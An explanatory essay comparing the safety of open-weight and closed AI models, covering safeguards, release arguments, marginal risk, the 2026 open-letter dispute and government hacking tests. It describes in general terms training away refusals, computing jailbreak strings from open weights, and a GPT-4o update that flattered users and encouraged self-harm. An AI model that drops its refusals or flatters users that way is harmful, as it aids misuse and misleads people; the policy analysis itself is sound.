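# Are open-weight AI models less safe than closed ones? The evidence, and how surveys ask the question

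## What open-weight and closed models are, and what "safer" can mean

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and other people use it through an app or a programming interface. Both kinds include large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether publishing the weights of the most capable models makes them more dangerous, and many participants in the debate have money at stake. Closed developers sell access to their models, and Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) recounts that more than 20 companies joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in an open letter warning Washington against "premature restrictions" on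 open weights.

### Weights and the range of access

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the next. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using enormous amounts of text, to improve the model's outputs. The finished weights are stored as a set of files. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished files costs very little. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission, and can also train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. Computing power does limit who can run the largest models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from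 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer.

Bengio and colleagues list the ways a company can handle access to a model, from secrecy to full publication. It may use the model internally and give outsiders no access, as Google did with Flamingo. It may offer hosted access, where people use the model through one application, as Midjourney's customers do. It may offer an application programming interface (API), which lets outside programmers send requests from their own software and receive answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. Some companies also sell fine-tuning through the API, so a customer can supply examples and use a customised version without receiving its weights. People usually call all of these arrangements closed. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for download. The developer can also publish the training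 data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

Companies also restrict access in ways that this ladder does not quite capture. Anthropic, for instance, withheld its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns and gave access only to a restricted group. Zhang (2026) discusses this case in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Zhang concedes that "open versus closed" is a reductive way to describe these arrangements, but keeps the distinction because developers do have to choose whether to release the weights publicly.

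As of early December 2026, the main closed developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The best-known open-weight developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.AI (GLM) in China, and Meta, Amazon and Mistral in the West. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 led overall, that the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and that Amazon's Ergo was the strongest American open-weight model. OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma.

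Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at the time. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call for precautions for open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous domains approach or match the current best, and no extra burden on the many smaller ones. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI developed the framework together. Z.AI publishes open-weight models and benefits if governments accept the practice.

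### Open weights and open-source AI

Journalists, companies and survey writers often call any downloadable model "open source". In software, that term generally means that the public gets the human-readable code the program was built from, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Weights are a poor equivalent of source code because a person can use them to run the model and change its behaviour, but can't learn from them what data went into the model or how the developer trained it. James Landay of Stanford HAI, who wants universities to build fully open models, calls publishing weights alone "open distribution".

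The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, approved a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. According to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), a developer must give unrestricted access to the weights, the code for building and training the system, and the code for creating the dataset. The developer must also release the training data or, if it cannot legally share the data, enough detail for others to reproduce it. This exception for data is still contested. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reserves "fully open source" for systems that include the data itself, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and finds no agreed definition. Tse and colleagues write that the OSI's definition treats openness as a spectrum, but the OSI's executive director,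 Stefano Maffulli, has described open source as a threshold that a system either meets or fails.

By the OSI's standard, almost none of the models in this dispute are open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so this finding goes against how its own side usually uses the term. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, but withholds its training data. Other developers write their own licence terms, which Lambert catalogues in *Open Language Models* (2026). Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3 and earn above $20 million, and Meta attaches an acceptable-use policy to Llama. Lambert, who builds open models, adds that courts have hardly tested such terms.

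An outsider with the weights can test a model's behaviour and examine its internals, but cannot readily check whether someone slipped poisoned examples into the training data. People often use "open weights" and "open source" interchangeably, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), so two survey respondents who both endorse "open-source AI" may have quite different releases in mind.

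### What a developer can still control after release

Developers guard against misuse of their models at two levels. Model-level safeguards are in the weights. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, or tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of it by removing certain texts from the training data. System-level safeguards run outside the model, on the computers of whoever hosts it. They include filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, identity checks and account bans. Developers of frontier closed models combine both levels, since each sometimes fails. Users have long found "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and these work on both open-weight and closed models.

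Publishing the weights affects the two levels differently. A trained refusal is part of the model people download, and it works until somebody trains it away. A filter is included only if the developer chooses to publish one alongside the model. Many deployers will find one useful, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the model can trivially switch the filter off.

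| Safeguard | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer can retrain the model and replace it for every user at once | Users can train them away; the developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to adopt it |
| Knowledge kept out of training | The gap stays unless the developer fills it | The gap stays until someone adds the knowledge through further training |
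| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs and updates them | They work only where the host chooses to run them |
| Monitoring, identity checks, bans | The developer applies them to all customers | The developer can apply them only on its own hosted service |
| Withdrawal | The developer can shut the model down or restore an earlier version | Download sites can remove their copies; private copies go on working |
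| Terms of use | The developer can cut off a customer who breaks them | The developer can sue, if it can find out who broke them |

Two OpenAI models illustrate the row on withdrawal. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluations found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Four months later it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have done little more than publish a corrected version and ask people to switch to it.

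Zhang slightly overstates the case in writing that none of the developer's interventions exist once the weights are public. DeepSeek, for example, also sells access to its models and can filter and monitor that service like any closed provider. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, can delete versions that people have modified for harmful purposes. Bengio and colleagues judge this a significant barrier for casual offenders, though a determined one can find another copy. Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee control either. Researchers have shown that customers can weaken a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning APIs, and a thief who stole the weights could use them as freely as someone who downloaded an open model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

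The remaining difference is that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but cannot take back weights it has already published.

### Four meanings of "safer"

Calling open-weight models "less safe" can mean at least four things, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to another.

In policy debates, "safer" most often refers to misuse, meaning that a model is less likely to help someone who wants to do harm, for instance by writing malicious software or explaining how to make a pathogen. A model can be safe in this sense because it refuses to help or because it doesn't know how. The difference is important for open weights because users can remove a model's refusals far more easily than they can teach it a science. Tse and colleagues argue that the danger from frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because the largest models need so much hardware and skill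 to run and retrain. Serious assessments of misuse also consider marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do.

A company's head of security will more likely think of the organisation that deploys the model. Here "safer" covers whether confidential data stays inside the organisation, whether attackers can manipulate the model or have planted a hidden flaw in it, how quickly fixes arrive, and whether the service will remain available. Open weights help protect data because an organisation can run the model on its own machines. But a downloaded model may have passed through several parties, any of which could have tampered with it, and the organisation must install fixes itself. Organisations that use closed models depend on the provider and on the provider's government. In 2026 a US Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take two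 of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Customers who depended on them had no way to keep them running, whereas a copy on a customer's own server does not stop when its developer closes a service.

Alignment researchers instead call a model safer if it is less likely to act against its user's intentions, for example by deceiving the user or taking actions nobody authorised. The extreme case is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's command. Publishing a model's weights does not in itself make the model more deceptive. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks for this reason, stating that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse. However, one of the two organisations behind that judgement publishes open weights, and a lack of evidence is weak support when few people have looked for it. Openness could also affect this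 kind of safety indirectly. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes accidentally erodes a model's safety training, and developers who build on an open model inherit its faults, including any ability to evade monitoring. But open weights also let independent researchers study a model's internals, which is how some of those faults are found.

In the widest sense, the safer practice is the one that leaves society better off once benefits and the distribution of power are also counted. Open weights let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect and let scientists without large budgets study advanced systems. They also weaken a few firms' control over who gets access and at what price. Landay regards that concentration of power as the main danger of closed models, though he does not consider them less safe in the moment. Smith and colleagues are more doubtful that open weights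 would reduce it, since firms that own the computing power can publish weights selectively and keep their position. People who agree on all the facts about misuse could still disagree about which practice is safer in this sense, because they weigh a small chance of catastrophe against broad everyday benefits differently. Summaries of the evidence can also misstate how benefits compare with risks. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, but in that report Bengio and colleagues wrote this only about models "not capable enough to be dangerous", which excludes much of what the framework is about.

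An open-weight model can be safer than a closed one in one sense and less safe in another. Suppose a hospital wants software to draft notes from patient records. If it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, no records go to an outside company, so the data is safer than if the hospital sent each case to a closed model through an API. But a fraudster can download the same model, train away its refusals and write scam messages with nobody monitoring, so the risk of misuse is higher.

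### Comparing two models, or two release policies

The question can also be about whether one particular model is safer than another, or about whether publishing a model's weights makes it less safe, and a test that answers the first may prove little about the second. Suppose a laboratory sends the same thousand harmful requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, and Kimi answers more of them. The result would help a company choose between the two products, but it would be weak evidence about the effect of openness, because the models also differ in their developers, training data, capability and the effort put into teaching them to refuse. Moonshot AI could close such a gap with better safety training and still publish the weights. An open-weight model could also refuse more requests than a closed one on the day of release, then lose that advantage a week later when someone uploads a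 version without the refusals.

A comparison of release policies holds the model fixed and changes only who may have the weights. For gpt-oss-120b, this means comparing what people did with the downloaded model, including every modified version, with what they would have done had OpenAI offered it only through an API. Researchers can't observe both outcomes, but they can get partial evidence from experiments, such as testing a model before and after an attacker has retrained it, and from records of actual misuse. They also have to decide which alternative to compare with open release. A developer can choose a staged release, opening a model first to vetted users and later to everyone. And if one company keeps its weights private, the people who wanted them may download a rival's.

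## The arguments for and against releasing weights

Critics of publishing a model's weights focus on the control its developer gives up, while supporters point to what everyone else can then do with the model. Two papers on foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks, set out most of the arguments. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) concluded that open release had brought substantial net benefits so far, but that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) found that existing research was not enough to show how much open models add to most kinds of misuse. Seger and several co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that studies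 severe risks from AI. Several of Kapoor's co-authors worked for organisations that build, host or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI.

### Three arguments against release

Testing before release cannot reveal everything a model can do, and users have sometimes found new abilities in a model many months after its release. If one of those abilities turns out to be dangerous, only a developer that has kept the weights private can withdraw the model, so nobody should publish a highly capable model without strong evidence that it has no undiscovered dangerous abilities. Seger and colleagues add that publishing a corrected version would not solve the problem. Users usually want updates to ordinary software because they make it work better, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, which gives people who wanted that ability a reason to keep the old version.

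The best reply is that closed models usually reach a given level of ability first, so governments and companies can learn what that level makes possible before anyone can download a model that has it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander makes this point about AI systems that escape human control, and it applies to misuse as well. Alexander estimates the lag at about six months, while Raschka's more recent estimate is three months. How much this warning helps also depends on the danger, since a company can repair a flaw in its software within three months but nobody can develop, make and distribute a new vaccine that fast.

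A second argument against releasing weights is that people can cheaply train away a model's refusals. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a team that did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 of computing. A developer's safety tests are therefore weak evidence of how altered versions will behave, and a model that would be dangerous without its refusals is too dangerous to release with open weights. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of open models to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

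Supporters of release can answer that developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, a researcher who worked on this method reports that it withstood hostile retraining far better than earlier techniques. The method suits biology, where developers can identify many of the texts that contain dangerous knowledge. It is probably much less suited to preventing hacking, because finding flaws in programs takes many of the same skills as writing programs. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe by comparison, since attackers can weaken their safeguards through fine-tuning APIs. Toh and Jain accept this, but point out that the provider can detect such an attack and cut off the customer's access.

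The remaining argument against open release is that it makes misuse harder to investigate as well as harder to stop. The provider of a closed model can keep records for investigators, but the developer of an open model doesn't get these records when somebody runs a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues extend this argument to fake images and text. A provider can add a hidden mark to whatever its model produces, but a user with the weights can run the model without the marking or train it away.

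This assumes that monitoring works, and often it may not. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a request to search a program for security flaws can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or the program's maintainers. They also note that many people use open models through hosting companies, which know what models their customers are running and could watch for abuse. This matters more for the largest models, which few people can run at home. But a hosting company has to choose to monitor its customers, and a government or a rich criminal group can buy its own machines.

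### Three arguments for release

Releasing a model's weights should lead people to find and fix more of its faults, because many more people can look for them, including people the developer would never have hired. Some research, such as work on a model's internals, is possible only with the weights. Closed developers regularly retire old models, which stops others from repeating experiments on them, and they have little reason to publicise embarrassing results.

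Seger and colleagues reply that developers can get much of this benefit while keeping the weights private. They can give auditors privileged access, pay outsiders to attack the model, or build a special interface through which researchers can alter it. Publishing the weights also does little for researchers who lack the computers to run the largest models. But under these private arrangements, the developer decides who may study its model and which questions they can ask. Seger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an independent body grant access instead. No such body can yet make every developer comply, so for now the argument that open weights allow outside inspection remains fairly strong, though more for finding faults than for getting fixes installed.

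Supporters also argue that releasing weights helps defenders. Criminals and hostile governments will get advanced AI anyway, they say, and the people who protect hospitals, banks and power stations need tools of similar strength. A closed provider may charge too much, refuse a request that looks like hacking, or withdraw its service. With open weights, defenders don't depend on a provider, so publishing them should better protect society. Supporters cite the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, when the company turned to open models after closed ones refused to analyse the attack logs, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

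But giving attackers and defenders the same model does not necessarily help them equally. A security team can use a model to find a flaw and may fix it within days. If a model helped someone make a dangerous virus, defenders would need months or years to produce and distribute a vaccine. Developers can also help defenders without giving everyone the model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early access to its cybersecurity models without releasing the weights, The Next Web reports. However, such a scheme reaches only the organisations the developer chooses, and attackers can target the rest. The argument that open weights help defenders is therefore fairly strong for cybersecurity, where speed and wide access matter most, but weak for biology.

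The third argument is that releasing weights spreads power and reduces the number of single points of failure. If much of the economy comes to depend on AI and a few companies control the best models, those companies will decide what everyone else may do with them, and a single fault could affect a great many users. Kapoor and colleagues compare such a fault with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that put a large share of the world's computers at risk because so many relied on the same families of processor. Open weights let other people run, adapt and replace models on their own terms.

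However, open models can also create dependence. If thousands of products build on a handful of open models, Tse and colleagues warn, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it. Seger and colleagues add that only a few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Publishing the weights spreads control over how people use that model, but hardly any control over how companies build the next one. The original developer can even strengthen its position by copying outsiders' improvements into its own products and hiring the people who made them. A private company also still decides whether to publish. People who worry mainly about who builds the most capable systems will therefore need other remedies.

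### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

Many supporters of open weights point to the history of open-source software. Programmers around the world read and improve the code of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and this has helped to make it secure. Seger and colleagues accept this but doubt that the same would be true of highly capable models. They draw on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on when publishing something helps defenders more than attackers. That depends on what attackers could have found out anyway, and on how easily defenders can develop a solution and get people to adopt it.

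| Question | Ordinary software | Highly capable open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers manage without publication? | Often, because many flaws are easy to find | Less easily, because the weights let them probe and retrain the model |
| Can outsiders help to find a remedy? | Yes, many programmers can | Some can, but the work is slow and needs costly computing |
| Does the remedy work? | A patch usually closes the flaw completely | Often only in part, since the cause may be unclear |
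| Does it reach users? | Often, through automatic updates | Only where users choose to adopt the new version |

The last row matters most for misuse. People want flaws in their web browser repaired because those flaws endanger them. Attackers who misuse a model endanger other people, so they have no reason to install a safer version, even if public review produces one.

The comparison with software holds better in other ways. Outsiders do find and fix ordinary bugs in open models, and they adapt the models to uses the developer never thought of. Seger and colleagues also admit that fixing software is less straightforward than the table suggests, because companies often keep running old versions long after a patch appears. They call their conclusion tentative and expect the balance to vary by model and type of attack. That seems right. Experience with software gives a reason to expect benefits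 from openness, but it can't show that those benefits outweigh the harm from a model that attackers find useful.

### Marginal risk

All six arguments leave open how much difference a release makes. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if the same instructions are on the first page of a web search. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add to that from closed models or older technology. Their method has six steps:

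1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens already.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse and found that six had left some out. Those six could still be right about the dangers they described, but they had not shown that open models increased those dangers. Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two risks themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that search automatically for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open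 image models could be tuned to depict a particular person and could run on an ordinary laptop. The judgment about software flaws dates from early 2024 and now looks outdated. By August 2026, Alexander described AI systems as perhaps better than any human at hacking.

In an invented example, 1,000 people each attempt the same kind of attack. With existing tools, 10 succeed. If they can also use a closed model with safeguards, 12 succeed, because a few get past the safeguards. If they can use an open-weight model instead, 20 succeed.

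| What the attackers can use | Successes out of 1,000 | Added to existing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 10 | 0 |
| A safeguarded closed model | 12 | 2 |
| An open-weight model | 20 | 10 |
| An open-weight model, when better defences cut success by 40% | 12 | 2 |

The open release leads to 8 more successful attacks than the closed one, but it may also help defenders. If the extra defence prevents 40% of the 20 successful attacks under the open release, 12 remain, the same number as under the closed release. If it prevents only 25%, 15 attacks succeed and the closed release is safer by 3. If it prevents more than half, fewer than 10 succeed, and the open release leaves people better off than they were before either model existed. Only defence that the open release makes possible counts towards these percentages. If a security company could have done the same work with a closed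 model, that work should be counted under both policies.

The 40% figure depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If they are poor and 16 attackers get past them, the gap shrinks to 4, and defenders need to prevent only 20% of the attacks that the open model makes possible. Two people can accept the same method and still disagree about release because one thinks closed models' safeguards often fail or expects defenders to act quickly. Better measurements could settle that disagreement.

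The example also simplifies by holding the number of attackers at 1,000, although an easy tool might lead more people to try. If 1,500 tried and 2% succeeded as before, there would be 30 successes. The example ignores the size of attacks, counting a stolen password the same as an epidemic. Kapoor and colleagues say that the method itself does not weigh the harm against the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding a model, and that it cannot count dangers nobody has thought of.

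### The moving baseline

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and critics object that the usual baseline rises as more dangerous models are released. In the invented example, suppose every developer releases a model if it adds no more than 2 successes per 1,000 attackers compared with the most dangerous model already available. The first release could raise the number from 10 to 12, and the second from 12 to 14. After ten releases, 30 attackers in 1,000 could succeed, three times as many as at the start, even though every developer followed the rule.

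*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes this objection and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The baseline can be a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or one that includes the most dangerous models already in circulation. A release that looks serious against the first baseline can look trivial against the second.

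*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found that the safety policies of at least six leading companies included some form of comparison with rivals as of October 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable protection. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues warn that the least careful company could then set the standard for the rest.

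The objection is especially serious for open weights because a dangerous open-weight model stays in circulation and makes every later release look milder. The developer of a dangerous closed model can withdraw it, which lowers the baseline again. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore argues that developers should not justify an open release by comparing it with earlier open releases. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it relied partly on a comparison with existing models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls that baseline a "moving target".

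Developers can reasonably argue that if an equally dangerous model is already free to download, holding back their own gives up the benefits and prevents little harm. In its policy, OpenAI also promised to announce any weakening of its safeguards and to keep them stronger than the competitor's. But Williams and colleagues show that the argument holds only if several things are true. The company has to know how capable and how well protected its rival's model is, which is hard to establish from outside. Criminals have to know about the rival's model and be able to switch to it easily. And the two models must not be more useful together than either is alone, a condition the brief describes as unlikely to hold.

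The defence can justify a single release, but it does not work as a rule for everyone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends deciding how much total risk is tolerable, then measuring each addition against that fixed limit. It also notes that stronger defences can keep the added risk low even as models improve. A developer could report the increase in risk over the models available today and the increase over a fixed year such as 2023. A company could use the first figure to see what its own decision changes, and a government could use the second to see how much risk has grown since that year.

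### The open letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 these arguments became a public dispute between companies. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. PPC Land counted 77 signatories in late July, *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 on 3 August.

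Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and refrain from restricting open models. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, as a normal technique.

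They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control and altered versions are difficult to trace. They reply that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also argue against concentration, and say that a broad community can find weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They want protections to address harms that have occurred, and they object to treating closed systems as safer by default. Their evidence is the history of open-source software, which is weakest for the kind of misuse that worries their opponents.

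In a reply published on 27 July, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he sees publishing weights as irrelevant to that risk. His second fear is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will have serious faults of their own. He thinks open weights may well be riskier in these respects, because developers can't easily monitor, protect or withdraw them. He adds that banning American businesses from using such models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing the crimes.

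Amodei proposes three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. But he disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives the example of a virus that a model could help someone weaponise quickly, while a defence would take years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions.

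The two sides are closer than the quarrel suggested, since the signatories do not argue that every model is safe to publish and Amodei does not argue that all of them should stay closed. The hard case is a powerful open-weight model that fails its tests, and Amodei does not spell out what should happen to it. Alexander notes that Amodei praises only those open models that lack dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If nobody may publish a model that fails, a testing requirement would in effect ban the most capable open models. The signatories want to wait for demonstrated harm, but by then the weights would already be public.

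Alexander would still wait before pushing for restrictions. He expects open frontier models to cause a disaster eventually, but he thinks governments will act after a small one, and that fighting for restrictions now would use up political support and fail. He admits this reasoning might not hold for biological attacks, which are so rare that AI could go from helping attackers slightly to helping them enormously before anyone attempted one.

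There are commercial interests behind the letter besides Nvidia's chip sales. Hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which also signed, earn money by running open models for customers. Companies that buy AI, such as Uber and DoorDash, gain from cheaper alternatives to closed models. The letter's defence of distillation benefits developers who train their models on the outputs of stronger competitors' models. Microsoft's list of signatories does not include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.AI, although their models were the ones at risk of a ban.

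Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). It was preparing to go public, and critics said that it wanted to protect its closed-model business. One of them was Kai-Fu Lee, who has his own interest as the founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models even though it would have helped Anthropic. But two of his three measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Nvidia would lose customers under the limit on chip sales. Google and OpenAI also earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, which makes their support somewhat more telling, although signing did not commit them to publish anything.

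### Openness in tiers

A developer can take a middle position between full publication and permanent secrecy by making a model more widely available as it demonstrates that this is safe. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes one version, in which most models would stay open to everyone. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only verified researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them access to the weights.

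Toh and Jain would have public bodies assign the tiers. Small models for education would be fully open. Users would have to register for more capable models meant for research and business, and the conditions would tighten as capability rises. Frontier models would stay off public download sites, and only vetted organisations would have access. An assessor would consider a model's capability, autonomy, purpose and safety record, and how dangerous its field of use is. The model would go into the strictest tier that any of these indicated, so a developer could not get a powerful system into the open tier by calling it educational. Tse and colleagues would leave the decision to developers but ask them to set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones.

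Seger and colleagues suggest using a staged release as a test. The developer first offers the model through an interface and watches how people use it. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards during this period, that is a strong sign that it should not publish the weights.

Tiers have drawbacks too. Each stage delays the benefits and gives competitors time to take customers. Someone has to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and small institutions may lose out. Restricted downloads can also leak. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, but they were publicly available within about a week, as Seger and colleagues recount. Sandboxes avoid that danger but rule out some of the research people want the weights for. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never qualify for any open tier, which would leave most of the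 world without them. People who support open weights mainly to spread power will find that hard to accept.

The evidence a government would need before imposing tiers is also disputed. In 2024, when models were much weaker, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor models and act as they improved. A country that imposed tiers on its own would bind its own developers, but its residents could still download models published abroad. Amodei makes the same point about mandatory testing, which he thinks would have to include China. He believes agreement is possible at least on biological weapons, because China would be as exposed to them as anyone else.

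## Tests that compare models as released

Government institutes, AI companies and security firms already run many of the tests that Amodei wants to make compulsory. They usually give a new open-weight model, as its developer released it, the same tasks as several closed models, and record how much it can do and how often it refuses. The most detailed results from 2026 concern hacking, where a tester can check whether an attack worked.

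### How testers measure lag and refusals

To estimate capability lag, a tester finds a closed model that scores about the same as the open-weight model and counts the months between their releases. Suppose an open-weight model from June solves 60% of a set of tasks, and closed models from February and April solve 58% and 75%. The lag is then about four months. A different set of tasks could give a different answer. A four-month lag can also be a large gap in ability if closed models have just improved sharply, or a small one if progress has been slow.

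Models rarely all take the same tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, gets round this with a method that psychologists developed for exams. As CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains, the method gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

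CAISI then finds the values that best fit the test results. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty should succeed half the time. On CAISI's charts, each additional 400 points of capability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger should succeed at that task about 91% of the time. The method treats capability as a single number, so it only roughly describes a model that is good at finding flaws but struggles to carry out a long attack.

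Measuring refusals involves more judgement. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gathers test results for the European Union's code of practice on AI. One of its hacking tests rates each reply on a scale from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code. Another asks legitimate security questions, because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe but be useless to defenders. Testers also try jailbreaks to see whether a model still refuses.

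### How far behind open-weight models are at hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of the lag. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The first part consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months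 earlier.

In the second part, the models attacked simulated company networks. The main network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when new.

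CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, which it finished on 8 July, gave similar estimates.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
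| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

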